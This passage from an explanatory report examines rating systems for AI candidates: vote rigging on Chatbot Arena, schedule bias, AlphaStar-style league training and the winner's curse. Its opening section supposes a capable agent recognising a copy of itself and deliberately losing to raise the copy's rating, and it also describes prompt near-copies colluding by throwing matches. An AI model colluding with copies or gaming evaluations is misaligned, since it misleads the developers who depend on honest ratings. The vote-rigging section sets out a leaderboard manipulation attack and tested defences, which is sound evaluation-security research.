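Throwing matches usually backfires for a candidate prompt in an optimiser, because losing points makes the prompt more likely to be deleted. A tendency to lose to unrelated prompts would disappear with it.

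A tendency to lose to relatives could survive selection. Suppose ten near-copies of a prompt all tend to lose to whichever of them is ahead. One copy's rating rises while the other nine fall, and the winner has nearly the same text as the rest. This helps the near-copies if the loop returns only the highest-rated candidate, but hurts them if it keeps half the pool, because fewer of them survive. Random pairing offers some protection in a large, varied pool, where relatives seldom meet, but little in a pool of ten after several generations of crossing the survivors with one another.

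Players can also hold back without deliberately losing games. When players learn only from each other, they can settle into a stable but mediocre level of play, where none of them exploits the others' weaknesses and so none has a reason to improve. Two overrated players with the same rating can also keep it by always drawing with each other, because a draw between equally rated players changes neither rating. An opponent who plays to win can disrupt either arrangement if the schedule pairs them with these players.

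A capable agent could deliberately raise the rating of a copy of itself by recognising the copy and conceding. The recorded result would be the same as for an honest loss, so a better check than inspecting the results is to play the candidates against opponents from outside the pool, as Liu and colleagues did with their simulated footballers.

### Rigging the votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena decide who wins, so someone can manipulate a rating by casting votes instead of recruiting players. Votes on matches between other models can also raise a model's rating.

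Suppose models T and A have split 100 votes evenly, model X has won 52 of its 100 votes against A, and T and X have never met. A Bradley-Terry fit rates T level with A, and X about 14 points above both. If somebody then adds ten votes for A over X, A has won 58 of its 110 votes against X, and the fit puts A about 19 points above X. T is still level with A, so it also overtakes X without playing another match.

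On a real leaderboard, every model has met many others, and one vote moves each rating very slightly. But all the ratings are fitted together, so a vote on almost any pair can also shift the other models' ratings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how much an attacker could gain by exploiting this effect. They worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid contaminating the live site. They had warned Chatbot Arena of the threat in September 2024.

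Their simulated attacker works out which models wrote the two anonymous answers and casts whichever vote most helps a chosen target. Voting only in the target's own matches is slow, because the site had more than 190 models and any one of them appeared in about 1% of battles. Using every match is much faster. These are the results for a target that started in 92nd place, taking the best variant of each approach:

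| Manipulated votes | Places gained by rigging only the target's matches | Places gained by rigging every match |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in the new battles. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. The 5,000 votes in the table are about 0.3% of the total. However, the table shows changes in rank, not rating, and where many models have nearly equal ratings, a small change in rating can move a model past several of them.

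The attacker in the table always knew which models it was voting on. When half the battles stayed anonymous, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from ten places to between four and six. Votes from honest users weakened the attack less, and 100,000 of them lowered the target by only about one place.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, in which the attacker had to guess the models' identities from the text of their answers. The target gained an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history, and three when the attacker had only the public ratings. This shows that such an attack could work, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried one out.

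They tested three defences:

- **Suspending users who repeat the same vote.** This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target wasn't playing. An attacker who votes at random in those matches avoids it.
- **Flagging users whose votes look unlike those of ordinary visitors.** This caught some attackers, but one who mixed in some normal votes cut the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain. The version of the attack that used only public ratings was hard to detect even without this disguise.
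- **Discarding votes that contradict the existing ratings.** The strictest filter ignored any win by a model whose expected score was below 30%. The attacker still gained six or seven places, down from about ten.

The filter would also distort a leaderboard where nobody colludes. A model rated 200 points below its opponent should win 24% of the time, and the strictest filter discards all of those wins. The stronger model then appears to win every match, so the fit would exaggerate the gap between them. The distortion would be worst for an underrated newcomer, because the filter would discard many of the wins that could correct its rating.

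## Can the match schedule alone favour a candidate?

A match schedule, usually set by a program, determines who meets whom, how often and in what order. It can distort the ratings, and sometimes change who comes first, even when every player tries to win, every result is honest and no player picks its own opponents.

### When the schedule doesn't matter

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, any schedule that connects all the players leads to the same ratings, given enough matches. Playing one pair ten times as often as another only adds evidence about that pair's relative strength. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that fitted ratings converge under a wide range of fixed schedules, including uneven ones that much of the earlier theory excluded.

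The schedule still affects precision. The error bound that Han and colleagues derive depends on effective resistance, a quantity from electrical circuits. If each match is a wire joining two players, the estimated rating gap between two players is more precise when many short routes connect them. Suppose ten equally strong players play 900 matches in total. If they form a line and each plays only its neighbours, 100 times each, the estimated gap between the players at the two ends has a standard error of about 104 points. If everyone plays everyone else 20 times, the standard error is about 35 points for every pair.

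### Three players in a circle

More matches can't remove the bias from a schedule when the Elo model doesn't fit the results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, like the rock, paper and scissors players earlier. If every pair plays equally often, all three again get equal ratings. Now suppose A and B play each other eight times as often as B and C do, and eight times as often as C and A do.

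C plays the other two equally often and scores 75% against one and 25% against the other, so its fitted rating has to be midway between theirs. Over its nine matches, A scores 8 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 6.25 points on average. If A is d points above B, and so d/2 above C, the fit must satisfy

8 × (expected score at gap d) + (expected score at gap d/2) = 6.25

The solution is a gap of about 152 points. Moving the extra matches to another pair puts another player on top:

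| Matches A–B : B–C : C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | +76 | −76 | 0 |
| 1 : 8 : 1 | 0 | +76 | −76 |
| 1 : 1 : 8 | −76 | 0 | +76 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | +191 | 0 | −191 |

Ratings are relative to the average of the three players. In the last row, A and C never meet, so A is rated 382 points above C even though C would beat A 75% of the time.

Such a schedule can arise without anyone planning it. In an evolutionary loop, A and B might survive several generations and meet repeatedly, while C arrives near the end. An organiser could also add A–B matches to help A, and the results would look the same.

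*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if no set of ratings reproduces every pair's win rate exactly, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. It also proves that each fixed schedule that connects the pool has exactly one set of ratings at which no system's rating is expected to change. Ratings can therefore settle even under a lopsided schedule, so their stability is no evidence that they are fair.

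### Misranking without a cycle

The players don't have to form a cycle. Tang and colleagues construct five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, where a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of their games. But the schedule contains only four pairings, in equal numbers:

| Pairing | Result | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 | 1 wins 99% | 798 points |
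| 2 v 4 | 2 wins 70% | 147 points |
| 4 v 5 | 4 wins 51% | 7 points |
| 3 v 5 | 3 wins 99% | 798 points |

Player 2 is rated only 154 points above player 5, measured through player 4, while player 3 is rated 798 points above player 5. Player 3 therefore finishes 644 points above player 2, which usually beats it. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of their games, but the schedule never pairs them.

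Error bars don't reveal the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 matches on this schedule and resampled them 100 times, as Chatbot Arena does to estimate uncertainty. The resulting ranges for players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order. The error comes from matches missing from the schedule, and resampling only measures how much luck there was in the matches played.

Tang and colleagues prove that if everyone draws opponents uniformly from the whole pool, the fitted order matches the order of average win rates, which is the correct one for players like these. The proof also covers pools where some players play more matches than others, as long as everyone faces the same mix of opponents, so unequal numbers of matches alone don't misorder players in the long run. Even with uniform pairing, the fit can misorder players if a stronger player beats every weaker one head-to-head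 but does worse than a weaker one against some third parties.

### Order, inactivity and close pairings

When Elo ratings are updated after each match, recent results count for more. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents, each new match shrinks the effect of earlier results by about 5%, so about half of a result's effect remains after 15 more matches. A player who starts at 1500 and plays ten opponents rated 1500 finishes at about 1515 after losing the first five matches and winning the rest, but at about 1485 after winning the first five and losing the rest. A schedule that saves a candidate's most favourable opponents for last therefore gives it an advantage, even if every candidate plays each opponent equally often.

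One remedy is to replay the same results in many random orders and average the ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) did this with 1,000 results between two language models. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tried up to 1,000 orders and found that averaging made the ratings more stable, although at least two models' ranks could still change.

Short schedules hurt underrated newcomers. A candidate with a true strength of 1700 that starts at 1500 and plays ten opponents rated 1500 reaches only about 1568 on average, again with K = 32. A leader that is overrated through luck benefits from playing less. If its rating is 1600 and its true strength is 1500, it should lose about 37 points over its next ten matches against opponents rated 1500, but it keeps those points if the schedule gives it no matches. A player can stop playing on purpose to protect a lead, but a scheduling program that gives priority to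 candidates with few matches can protect the leader's rating in the same way without anyone intending it.

Many schedulers pair players with similar ratings because a match with a 400-point gap, which the favourite nearly always wins, gives a Bradley-Terry fit only about a third as much information as an even match. But this pairing connects the top and bottom of the pool only through the players between them. Suppose each of three players beats everyone below it 75% of the time. The fit puts the top player 382 points above the bottom one if only neighbours play, but 263 points above if everyone plays everyone. Both schedules produce the correct order, but pairing only neighbours exaggerates the gap.

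Pairing by rating also creates a feedback loop, because the ratings determine who plays whom and the results then change the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work that found ratings may never settle under such a rule. Their own uniqueness proof assumes a fixed schedule.

### What happens in real data?

Real schedules are far from random. Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between the ratings of the two players in each match, which would be about zero under random pairing. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.40 in chess, 0.37 on Chatbot Arena and 0.19 in tennis. Hearthstone had the only negative correlation, at −0.07.

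Tang and colleagues also compared the chess ratings computed from the games in their original order with ratings from 100 random reorderings. The original ratings were a clear outlier (p = 0.01), so the pattern of games changed over time. This test can't show whether the pairings changed, the players' skill changed, or both. They argue that skill changes too, citing tennis rivalries in which the balance shifts dramatically, but they report no separate test of this.

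Despite this, they defend Elo as a forecasting tool. Its average prediction error approaches that of the best fixed Bradley-Terry ratings chosen with hindsight, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches per player, provided the step size is also reduced suitably. This holds for any schedule, even if players' skills change. In simulations of 1,000 players whose strengths drifted and who played only opponents of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while a more flexible system that gives each player several numbers got much worse.

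But the guarantee covers only the matches the schedule produces. In the five-player example, the ratings predict all four scheduled pairings perfectly and still rank players 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Forecasting scheduled matches is enough for a chess site, but an optimiser that keeps the top-rated candidate needs the order to be right, even between candidates that never met.

### AutoSG: fewer matches, more noise

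*AutoSG* compares 11 candidate solvers, all starting at 1500. In its first phase it pairs the candidates with the fewest matches until each has played three. It then continues until each has played at least six, choosing the pair with the highest priority:

priority = 1000 / (rating gap + 1) + 10 × (6 − average matches played by the pair)

The first term is 1,000 for two candidates with identical ratings and about 10 for two that are 100 points apart. The second term adds at most 30 in this phase, so closely rated pairs play first and a leader that is far ahead has to wait. The six-match minimum ensures that the leader still plays some matches.

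This schedule used 35 of the 55 matches in a full round robin (63.64%). It saved only 20 verdicts from a language model, in a setting where testing one antenna-design solver can take 75 hours of simulation. *AutoSG* also has a rule for skipping lopsided matches, but it can hardly ever apply, because it requires a rating gap of about 1,000 points when both candidates have played six matches.

The order of a candidate's results matters much more in *AutoSG* than in ordinary Elo. To make ratings move quickly, *AutoSG* starts K at 192, and K is still about 139 in a candidate's sixth match. Against opponents rated 1500, three wins followed by three losses would leave a candidate at about 1428, while the reverse order would leave it at about 1572. The program picks its final solver from these ratings.

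The developers checked the true rank of the chosen solver among the 11 candidates in nine runs and report that the method reliably finds a top performer. This is encouraging for the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the pairing rule helped, because they tested the rule and the judge together.

### PrefPO: the top two play again

*PrefPO* normally draws two prompts at random from a pool, has a language model compare their outputs, and rewrites the losing prompt. It adds the new version to the pool and keeps the old one. A variant, PrefPO-Elo, always compares the two top-rated prompts instead, to focus on improving the best ones. It uses K = 32 and starts new prompts at a rating of 1500.

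A single loss can eliminate a prompt. At least two prompts, the last winner and the newest arrival, are always rated 1500 or above, so a prompt that falls below 1500 never plays again. A newcomer that loses its first match is therefore eliminated. A prompt that wins its first match against an equally rated opponent rises to 1516, but if it then loses to a newcomer, it drops to 1499.3 and is eliminated too. The leader, however, has to keep playing, so it can't preserve a lucky rating by sitting out matches.

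The developers tested both versions on 148 difficult instruction-following tasks. The final prompt passed all 20 trial runs on 81.1% of tasks with Elo and 82.4% with random drawing, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggest that a single verdict provides too little information to rank prompts, so choosing by Elo is effectively random. The schedule could also have only a limited effect in this test, because *PrefPO* picked its final prompts by their pass rates over those 20 runs rather than by Elo.

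The one visible side effect was longer prompts, which grew to 6.4 times their original length with Elo, compared with 4.7 times with random drawing. A plausible reason is that when the leader keeps winning, the program rewrites the loser, then rewrites that rewrite, and so on, so additions pile up.

### What would a fairer schedule cost?

The most direct remedy is a balanced round robin, in which every pair meets equally often. One round takes n(n − 1)/2 matches for n candidates, which is 45 for ten candidates and 4,950 for a hundred. DEEVO starts with ten prompts but holds only five debates per generation.

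One round removes the imbalance but leaves plenty of noise. For 11 equally strong candidates, with all results fitted together, the approximate figures are:

| Schedule | Matches | Standard error of the gap between two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Six matches each, spread evenly | 33 | 190 points |
| One round robin | 55 | 150 points |
| Ten round robins | 550 | 47 points |

Measuring a rating gap to within 50 points takes hundreds of matches anyway, and spreading them evenly doesn't require any more. A sparse schedule saves matches mainly when rough ratings are enough.

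A round robin also takes few runs when each run yields a score that can be compared with every other system's. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares seven automated research systems on nine objectives, such as reducing a model's memory use. It calculates Elo ratings by comparing the systems in pairs on each objective, and 63 searches supply all 189 comparisons. If a language-model judge decides the comparisons instead, each pair needs a separate verdict.

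Requiring each of n candidates to play at least m matches takes fewer matches overall, as few as n × m/2. This minimum stops leaders from sitting out to protect their ratings and gives newcomers time to climb, but it doesn't even out the opponents that candidates face.

Refitting all the results together removes order effects without new matches, but it does not remove the 152 points. A plain fit also gives no finite rating to a candidate that has won every match, so small tournaments need an extra assumption to keep ratings finite.

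To remove the 152 points, the fit has to give each pair equal weight, however often it played. The three players in the circle then get equal ratings again. This method requires every pair to have played at least once. It also gives a single match between B and C as much weight as eight matches between A and B combined.

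## How does league training in the style of AlphaStar assign opponents?

A balanced schedule works well for comparing finished candidates, but it wastes effort during training because a learner gains little from opponents it already beats. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used an unbalanced schedule instead. A coordinating program gave its main agents extra games against the opponents that beat them most, and DeepMind trained other agents purely to find weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this league training. AlphaStar was the first program to reach the game's highest human league, and newer systems borrow its rules for assigning opponents.

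### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest source of opponents is self-play, where a system plays itself or its earlier versions. Each version learns to beat the one before, which helps only if beating the last version means being stronger overall. StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that self-play may repeat these cycles forever without making progress.

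Suppose a learner starts by playing rock, then learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. If each new version beats its predecessor 75% of the time and no other matches count, the Elo formula puts each version 191 points above the one before. After three steps, the learner is back to playing rock, but its rating is about 570 points higher.

Fictitious self-play trains each new version against opponents drawn with equal probability from all previous versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first two versions play rock and paper, the third faces an even mix of the two. Its best response is paper, which beats rock and draws with paper, whereas scissors would lose to rock as often as it beat paper. New versions keep cycling through the three moves, but each move's share of the history approaches a third. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture of past versions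 converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix that no opponent can beat on average.

That guarantee applies only to the mixture. The newest member may still play pure rock, so a developer who keeps only the latest or top-rated version doesn't get the guarantee.

### How PFSP weights opponents

Fictitious self-play is slow, because many games go to old versions that the learner beats almost every time. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) also draws opponents from past players, but it weights each one by the learner's chance of beating it, x:

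share of games against an opponent = f(x for that opponent) / (sum of f(x) over all past players)

AlphaStar uses two weighting functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x × (1 − x)

The default, f_hard, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often and gives no games to an opponent that never wins. A larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues leave p as a setting, and an open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses a squared weighting. The alternative, f_var, favours evenly matched opponents. AlphaStar uses it for struggling agents, since they learn little from games against far stronger opponents.

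For a learner with three past opponents and p = 2, the shares are:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |
| Overall win rate in training | 53% | 29% | 48% |

The learner is equally strong in every column, so its win rate in training is a poor measure of its strength. Improvement can even lower the win rate. If the learner raises its win rate against the middle opponent from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, f_hard assigns nearly all its games to the hardest opponent, and its overall win rate falls from 29% to 22%.

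This weighting pushes the learner to beat every opponent in the league. With equal shares, the learner could ignore a strong but rare counter-strategy and still have a good average, because it would meet that strategy in so few games.

### Main agents and exploiters

Every agent in AlphaStar's league began as a copy of a neural network that had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft II's three races. It periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league as a new player. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

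The agent types differ in their opponents, in when a frozen copy joins the league, and in how often the agent goes back to the human-imitating network:

| Agent | Opponents | A frozen copy joins the league | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play between the latest main agents; 50% PFSP over all past players; 15% PFSP over past main exploiters and past main agents that it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
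| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or, half of the time if it wins fewer than 20% of those games, their past versions, weighted by f_var | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | PFSP over all past players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

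A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither exploiter has to be hard to beat. Resets stop exploiters from sticking to one style, and frozen copies of them stay available as opponents, so agents can still face a strategy after the exploiter that found it has changed.

The 15% share protects the main agent against forgetting. In DI-engine's version, the program first looks for a past main exploiter that still beats the main agent often enough, then for a past version of the main agent that has become hard to beat again. If it finds neither, the games go to self-play.

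The coordinator picks opponents using an up-to-date table of win rates between pairs of players, without using Elo. Agents do not choose their opponents, but in principle one could deliberately lose to a weak opponent to be matched with it more often, then win until the table reflects its true strength. There is no sign that AlphaStar's agents did this, and their training gave them no reason to. Each game was rewarded separately, so a deliberate loss would have lowered an agent's reward without any credit for easier games later.

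### What the exploiters added

To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues retrained simplified versions on one map, with one race and a budget of 10 billion steps. They rated each version from 11,000 games against a set of test agents. The main agents reached 1540 when the league contained only main agents, 1693 when main exploiters were added, and 1824 when league exploiters were added too. Their Elo curve is flatter than the standard one, so these gaps mean smaller advantages than they would in chess. The comparison slightly favours the full league, because 20 of the 57 test agents are league exploiters, and only the full league included that kind of opponent in training.

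Another measure, relative population performance, compares whole leagues. Each league plays the mix of its members that has the highest expected win rate against the other league's best reply, and that win rate is its score. The scores were 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

Population performance can rise without any player's rating rising. With the same 75% win rates as before, a league with only a rock player scores 25% against a league with rock, paper and scissors players, because the second league can always send paper. Adding a paper player and a scissors player would raise the first league's score to 50%, although neither is rated higher than rock. In AlphaStar's case, part of the rise from 6% to 62% probably comes from being able to send exploiters. The Elo figures cover only the main agents, so they are better evidence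 that training against exploiters improved those agents.

Another set of runs compared ways to choose opponents for main agents alone. As a measure of forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

| Opponents in training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |
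| PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play finished only 21 Elo points behind the mixture, but on average some older version could beat the current agent more than half of the time. That weakness barely lowers the agent's Elo, because one bad match-up has little effect on a rating based on results against dozens of opponents. Plain self-play also finished 246 points above pure PFSP, so selecting by Elo would have favored it even though pure PFSP forgot far less. Part of the 246-point gap may come from the short training budget, since self-play learns fast at the start.

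### Opponents from outside the league

An agent can do well against its own league and still fail against unfamiliar play. To check for this, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents and kept them out of the league. Each followed a fixed strategy from a hand-picked set, such as early flying units or a cannon rush (an early attack using defensive turrets built near the opponent's base).

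As training went on, the main agents did better against the validation agents, and the main exploiters did worse. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. They also calculated which mix of all the players so far would be hardest to exploit. It consisted mostly of recent players, which suggests that the league was not cycling through the same strategies.

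DeepMind then tested the agents on Battle.net, the official online ladder, where the final versions earned ratings above those of 99.8% of ranked human players. Each final version played 30 games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. According to the paper, these games do not directly measure how exploitable the agents are in repeated play.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that grandmaster-level players easily beat AlphaStar in the published recordings with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. The cannon rush was one of the examples given for the validation set, so doing well against a trained agent's version of it did not guarantee success against a skilled human's. A ladder rating can stay high despite such a weakness as long as few opponents try to exploit it.

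### Why a rating would discard the exploiters

Suppose a league has a main agent, an exploiter and eight equally strong ordinary players. The main agent beats each ordinary player 75% of the time. The exploiter beats the main agent 80% of the time but wins 30% of its games against the ordinary players. If every pair plays equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the main agent about 129 Elo points above the ordinary players and the exploiter about 91 points below them.

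The exploiter therefore ranks last, 220 points behind a player it usually beats. A program that deleted the lowest-rated member would delete the exploiter first. PFSP with p = 2 would instead give it 56% of the main agent's games, because the main agent has the most to learn from it.

The main agent's training games also wouldn't give it a fair rating. It would win only 44% of them, and if the other players' ratings stayed fixed, its own would settle more than 200 points below its round-robin rating, about level with the exploiter's, with no change in how it plays. Vinyals and colleagues avoided this problem by running a separate round robin among all the league's players.

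In AlphaStar's league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a single rating orders them fairly well. Vinyals and colleagues counted only about 200 rock-paper-scissors cycles among main agents alone, but about 3 million that included at least one exploiter, requiring a win rate of at least 70% at each step. Exploiters made up most of the league, so perhaps 30 times as many possible trios included one as didn't, but that difference is far too small to explain 15,000 times as many cycles.

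The arithmetic suggests that selecting league members by Elo would remove useful exploiters, but DeepMind did not test this. Some newer systems do use ratings to choose members. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds a policy to its opponent pool once the policy's Elo is 10 points above the current best agent's. By the standard formula, a 10-point lead means an expected score of only 51.4% against that agent, but a specialist that beat the best agent and lost to all the others would probably never qualify.

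*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses K-best self-play to train a poker agent against a fixed-size league with Elo ratings. It adds opponents from outside the league: old versions of the agent and hand-written players with typical human flaws. These opponents are meant to teach the agent to punish bad play, which it gets little practice at against a league of strong players.

### TStarBot-X: when exploiters can't keep up

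AlphaStar needed 3,072 specialised processor cores for training and play. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar league at Tencent with about a fiftieth of AlphaStar's training speed, using one race and one map. The team first copied DeepMind's set-up directly: one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger but lost their variety, and after five days most of them relied on the same five kinds of unit.

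Resets caused much of the trouble. A single cycle would have taken more than ten days with as many training steps between resets as in AlphaStar, but with fewer steps the exploiters were too weak to challenge a main agent that was never reset.

Han and colleagues therefore gave exploiters better starting points. Some began from one of six networks, each tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others inherited the network of the past exploiter with the highest win rate against the main agent. A third type inherited from the exploiter with the highest win rate between 20% and 50%.

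Always inheriting from the most successful exploiter could fill the league with strong exploiters that all used similar strategies, which disrupted the main agent's training. So selecting exploiters by a direct measure of exploiting skill, rather than by overall Elo, can still reduce variety.

The main agent played 25% of its games in self-play, 60% under PFSP and 15% against past main agents that had become hard to beat. After 33 days it beat nearly all of the league's 117 players more than half the time, and it lost only one game against three ranked humans. But it had overfitted to a strong exploiter that walled off its base and then attacked with flying units. For a while, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a wall, before any sign of flying units. Concentrating games on the hardest opponent makes this kind of overreaction more likely.

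Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters. They suspected that extra games against the main agent's own past versions would work about as well, but they did not test this. In DeepMind's experiment, however, adding league exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 131 points. Both could be true because Han and colleagues trained at a much smaller scale, where league exploiters may be too weak to beat anyone and main agents would learn little from playing them.

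### ROA-Star: telling exploiters where to look

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped being able to beat the main agent. The main exploiters' decline in DeepMind's league may therefore mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or that the exploiters had become too weak to find the ones that remained. The rebuilt league ran for only ten days and on less hardware than DeepMind's, though, so its results may exaggerate the problem.

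Their own system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue, chosen from 193 that they extracted from human games. At each reset, an exploiter takes one of three forms:

- With probability 50%, it starts from the human-imitating network and learns a strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out. This is meant to uncover neglected strategies.
- With probability 30%, it starts from the current main agent and refines one of that agent's most successful strategies. This is meant to uncover errors of detail in how the main agent handles it.
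- With probability 20%, it explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

Agents in ROA-Star also learn to predict what the opponent is building and get rewards for useful scouting. After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player in both leagues:

| Measure | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
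| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the worst cases by 43, so an average understates how much more exploitable the rebuilt AlphaStar was. Each main agent had trained against players from its own league but not the other's. The table combines the effects of better exploiters and better scouting, although strategy-guided exploiters helped by themselves in shorter runs.

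After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three top professionals each played it 20 times. They could watch recordings between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games against them. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. A rating based on the early games would have overstated its strength against an opponent who had time to prepare. AlphaStar's opponents had much less opportunity to prepare because they played it anonymously on the ladder.

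### Training opponents in 2026

Many current projects use PFSP or a set of varied opponents without a full league of exploiters. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PFSP as a remedy for forgetting and wasted games. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, the agent plays 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against past versions, drawn with weights of (1 − x)^(1/2). For the three opponents in the earlier table, this lower exponent gives shares of 16%, 37% and 47%.

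*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the agent's own history and the rest from a fixed league of 20 policies, including four that race purely for lap time and ignore other racers. The league provides situations that self-play would miss, since an agent's past versions tend to race alike.

Training against older versions of an agent doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in this card game, playing only the current version worked slightly better than sampling earlier ones. The paper attributes this to older versions using up training games on mistakes that the agent can already punish. It adds that longer training might reverse the result. This is consistent with AlphaStar's short runs, where self-play also had a higher Elo than fictitious self-play.

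Self-play for language models is usually simpler than league training. Many of the methods that *SPADE* (2026) reviews train a model on its own outputs or pair it with one partner. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model plays every role in a game, with a different prompt for each.

Some newer forms of fictitious play use language models. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) gives a language model a written summary of its opponent's past policies and asks for a new policy that would do best against them on average. Digital Red Queen, a method described in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), uses a language model to evolve small programs that fight inside a simulated computer. Each new program competes against all the previous champions, so it can't succeed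 just by beating the latest one.

The nearest thing to a language-model league is the pool of eight models in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), which train by competing on maths problems. No model dominates the others, and about 41% of the duels are draws. With an untrained-by-duels baseline at 0.857, the four rules for choosing opponents gave these final scores:

| Rule for choosing opponents | Final score | Training rounds |
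|---|---|---|
| Gradually favour harder opponents | 0.878 | 2 |
| Favour the least difficult | 0.875 | 2 |
| Gradually favour easier opponents (default) | 0.865 | 8 |
| Favour the most difficult | 0.861 | 2 |

The developers suggest that too many games against very hard opponents make training noisy, a problem f_var is meant to avoid. But the scores are close, and the default rule ran for four times as many rounds as the others, so the ranking is weak evidence about which rule is best.

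*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) shows how much a self-trained language model's results can depend on the opponent. The model was trained on a repeated game between a hider and a seeker by playing against a frozen earlier copy of itself. Over 50 rounds, it finished about 27 points ahead of a simple rule that repeats winning choices and changes losing ones. Against GPT-5.4, a much more capable language model, it finished 10 to 12 points behind. Its results also rose and fell across six saved versions, so the latest was not reliably the best.

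## Why is the top-rated of many candidates usually weaker than its rating?

A developer who has saved six versions of a model, or evolved a hundred prompts, usually keeps the one with the highest rating. That rating will tend to be too high even if the schedule was fair, every candidate tried to win and the judge made no mistakes. Each rating comes from a limited number of matches, so it is partly luck, and the top-rated candidate has probably had more good luck than the rest. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

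### How precise is a rating?

Take a candidate that plays N matches without draws against correctly rated opponents and wins about half of them. Luck alone gives its score a standard error, or typical error, of 0.5 / √N. Near 50%, one percentage point of score is worth about 6.95 rating points, so

standard error of the rating = 695 × 0.5 / √N = 347 / √N

The error in a rating is about 110 points after 10 matches, 35 after 100 and 11 after 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes about 120,000 matches.

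Lopsided matches give less information, so the 347 in the formula becomes about 604 for a candidate that scores 91%. Draws reduce the error. *Stockfish patches*, a 2019 forum thread about the chess program Stockfish, quotes a 40,000-game match against an older release in which 70% of the games were draws. The formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, but the quoted 95% margin of 1.8 points implies only about 0.9.

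All this assumes that ratings are fitted to the full set of results. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives guarantees for how many matches such a fit needs to predict every pairing accurately, but these don't cover intransitive games. Ratings updated match by match are less precise because older results lose weight. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents, a rating fluctuates around true strength with a standard deviation of about 53 points. This is as imprecise as a fit to 42 matches, however many the candidate has played.

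A rating that is still close to its starting value is no more reliable. Suppose a prompt is 100 points stronger than its starting rating and plays five matches with K = 32. It gains about 20 points on average, but luck shifts that gain by about 30 points either way.

### The best of sixteen

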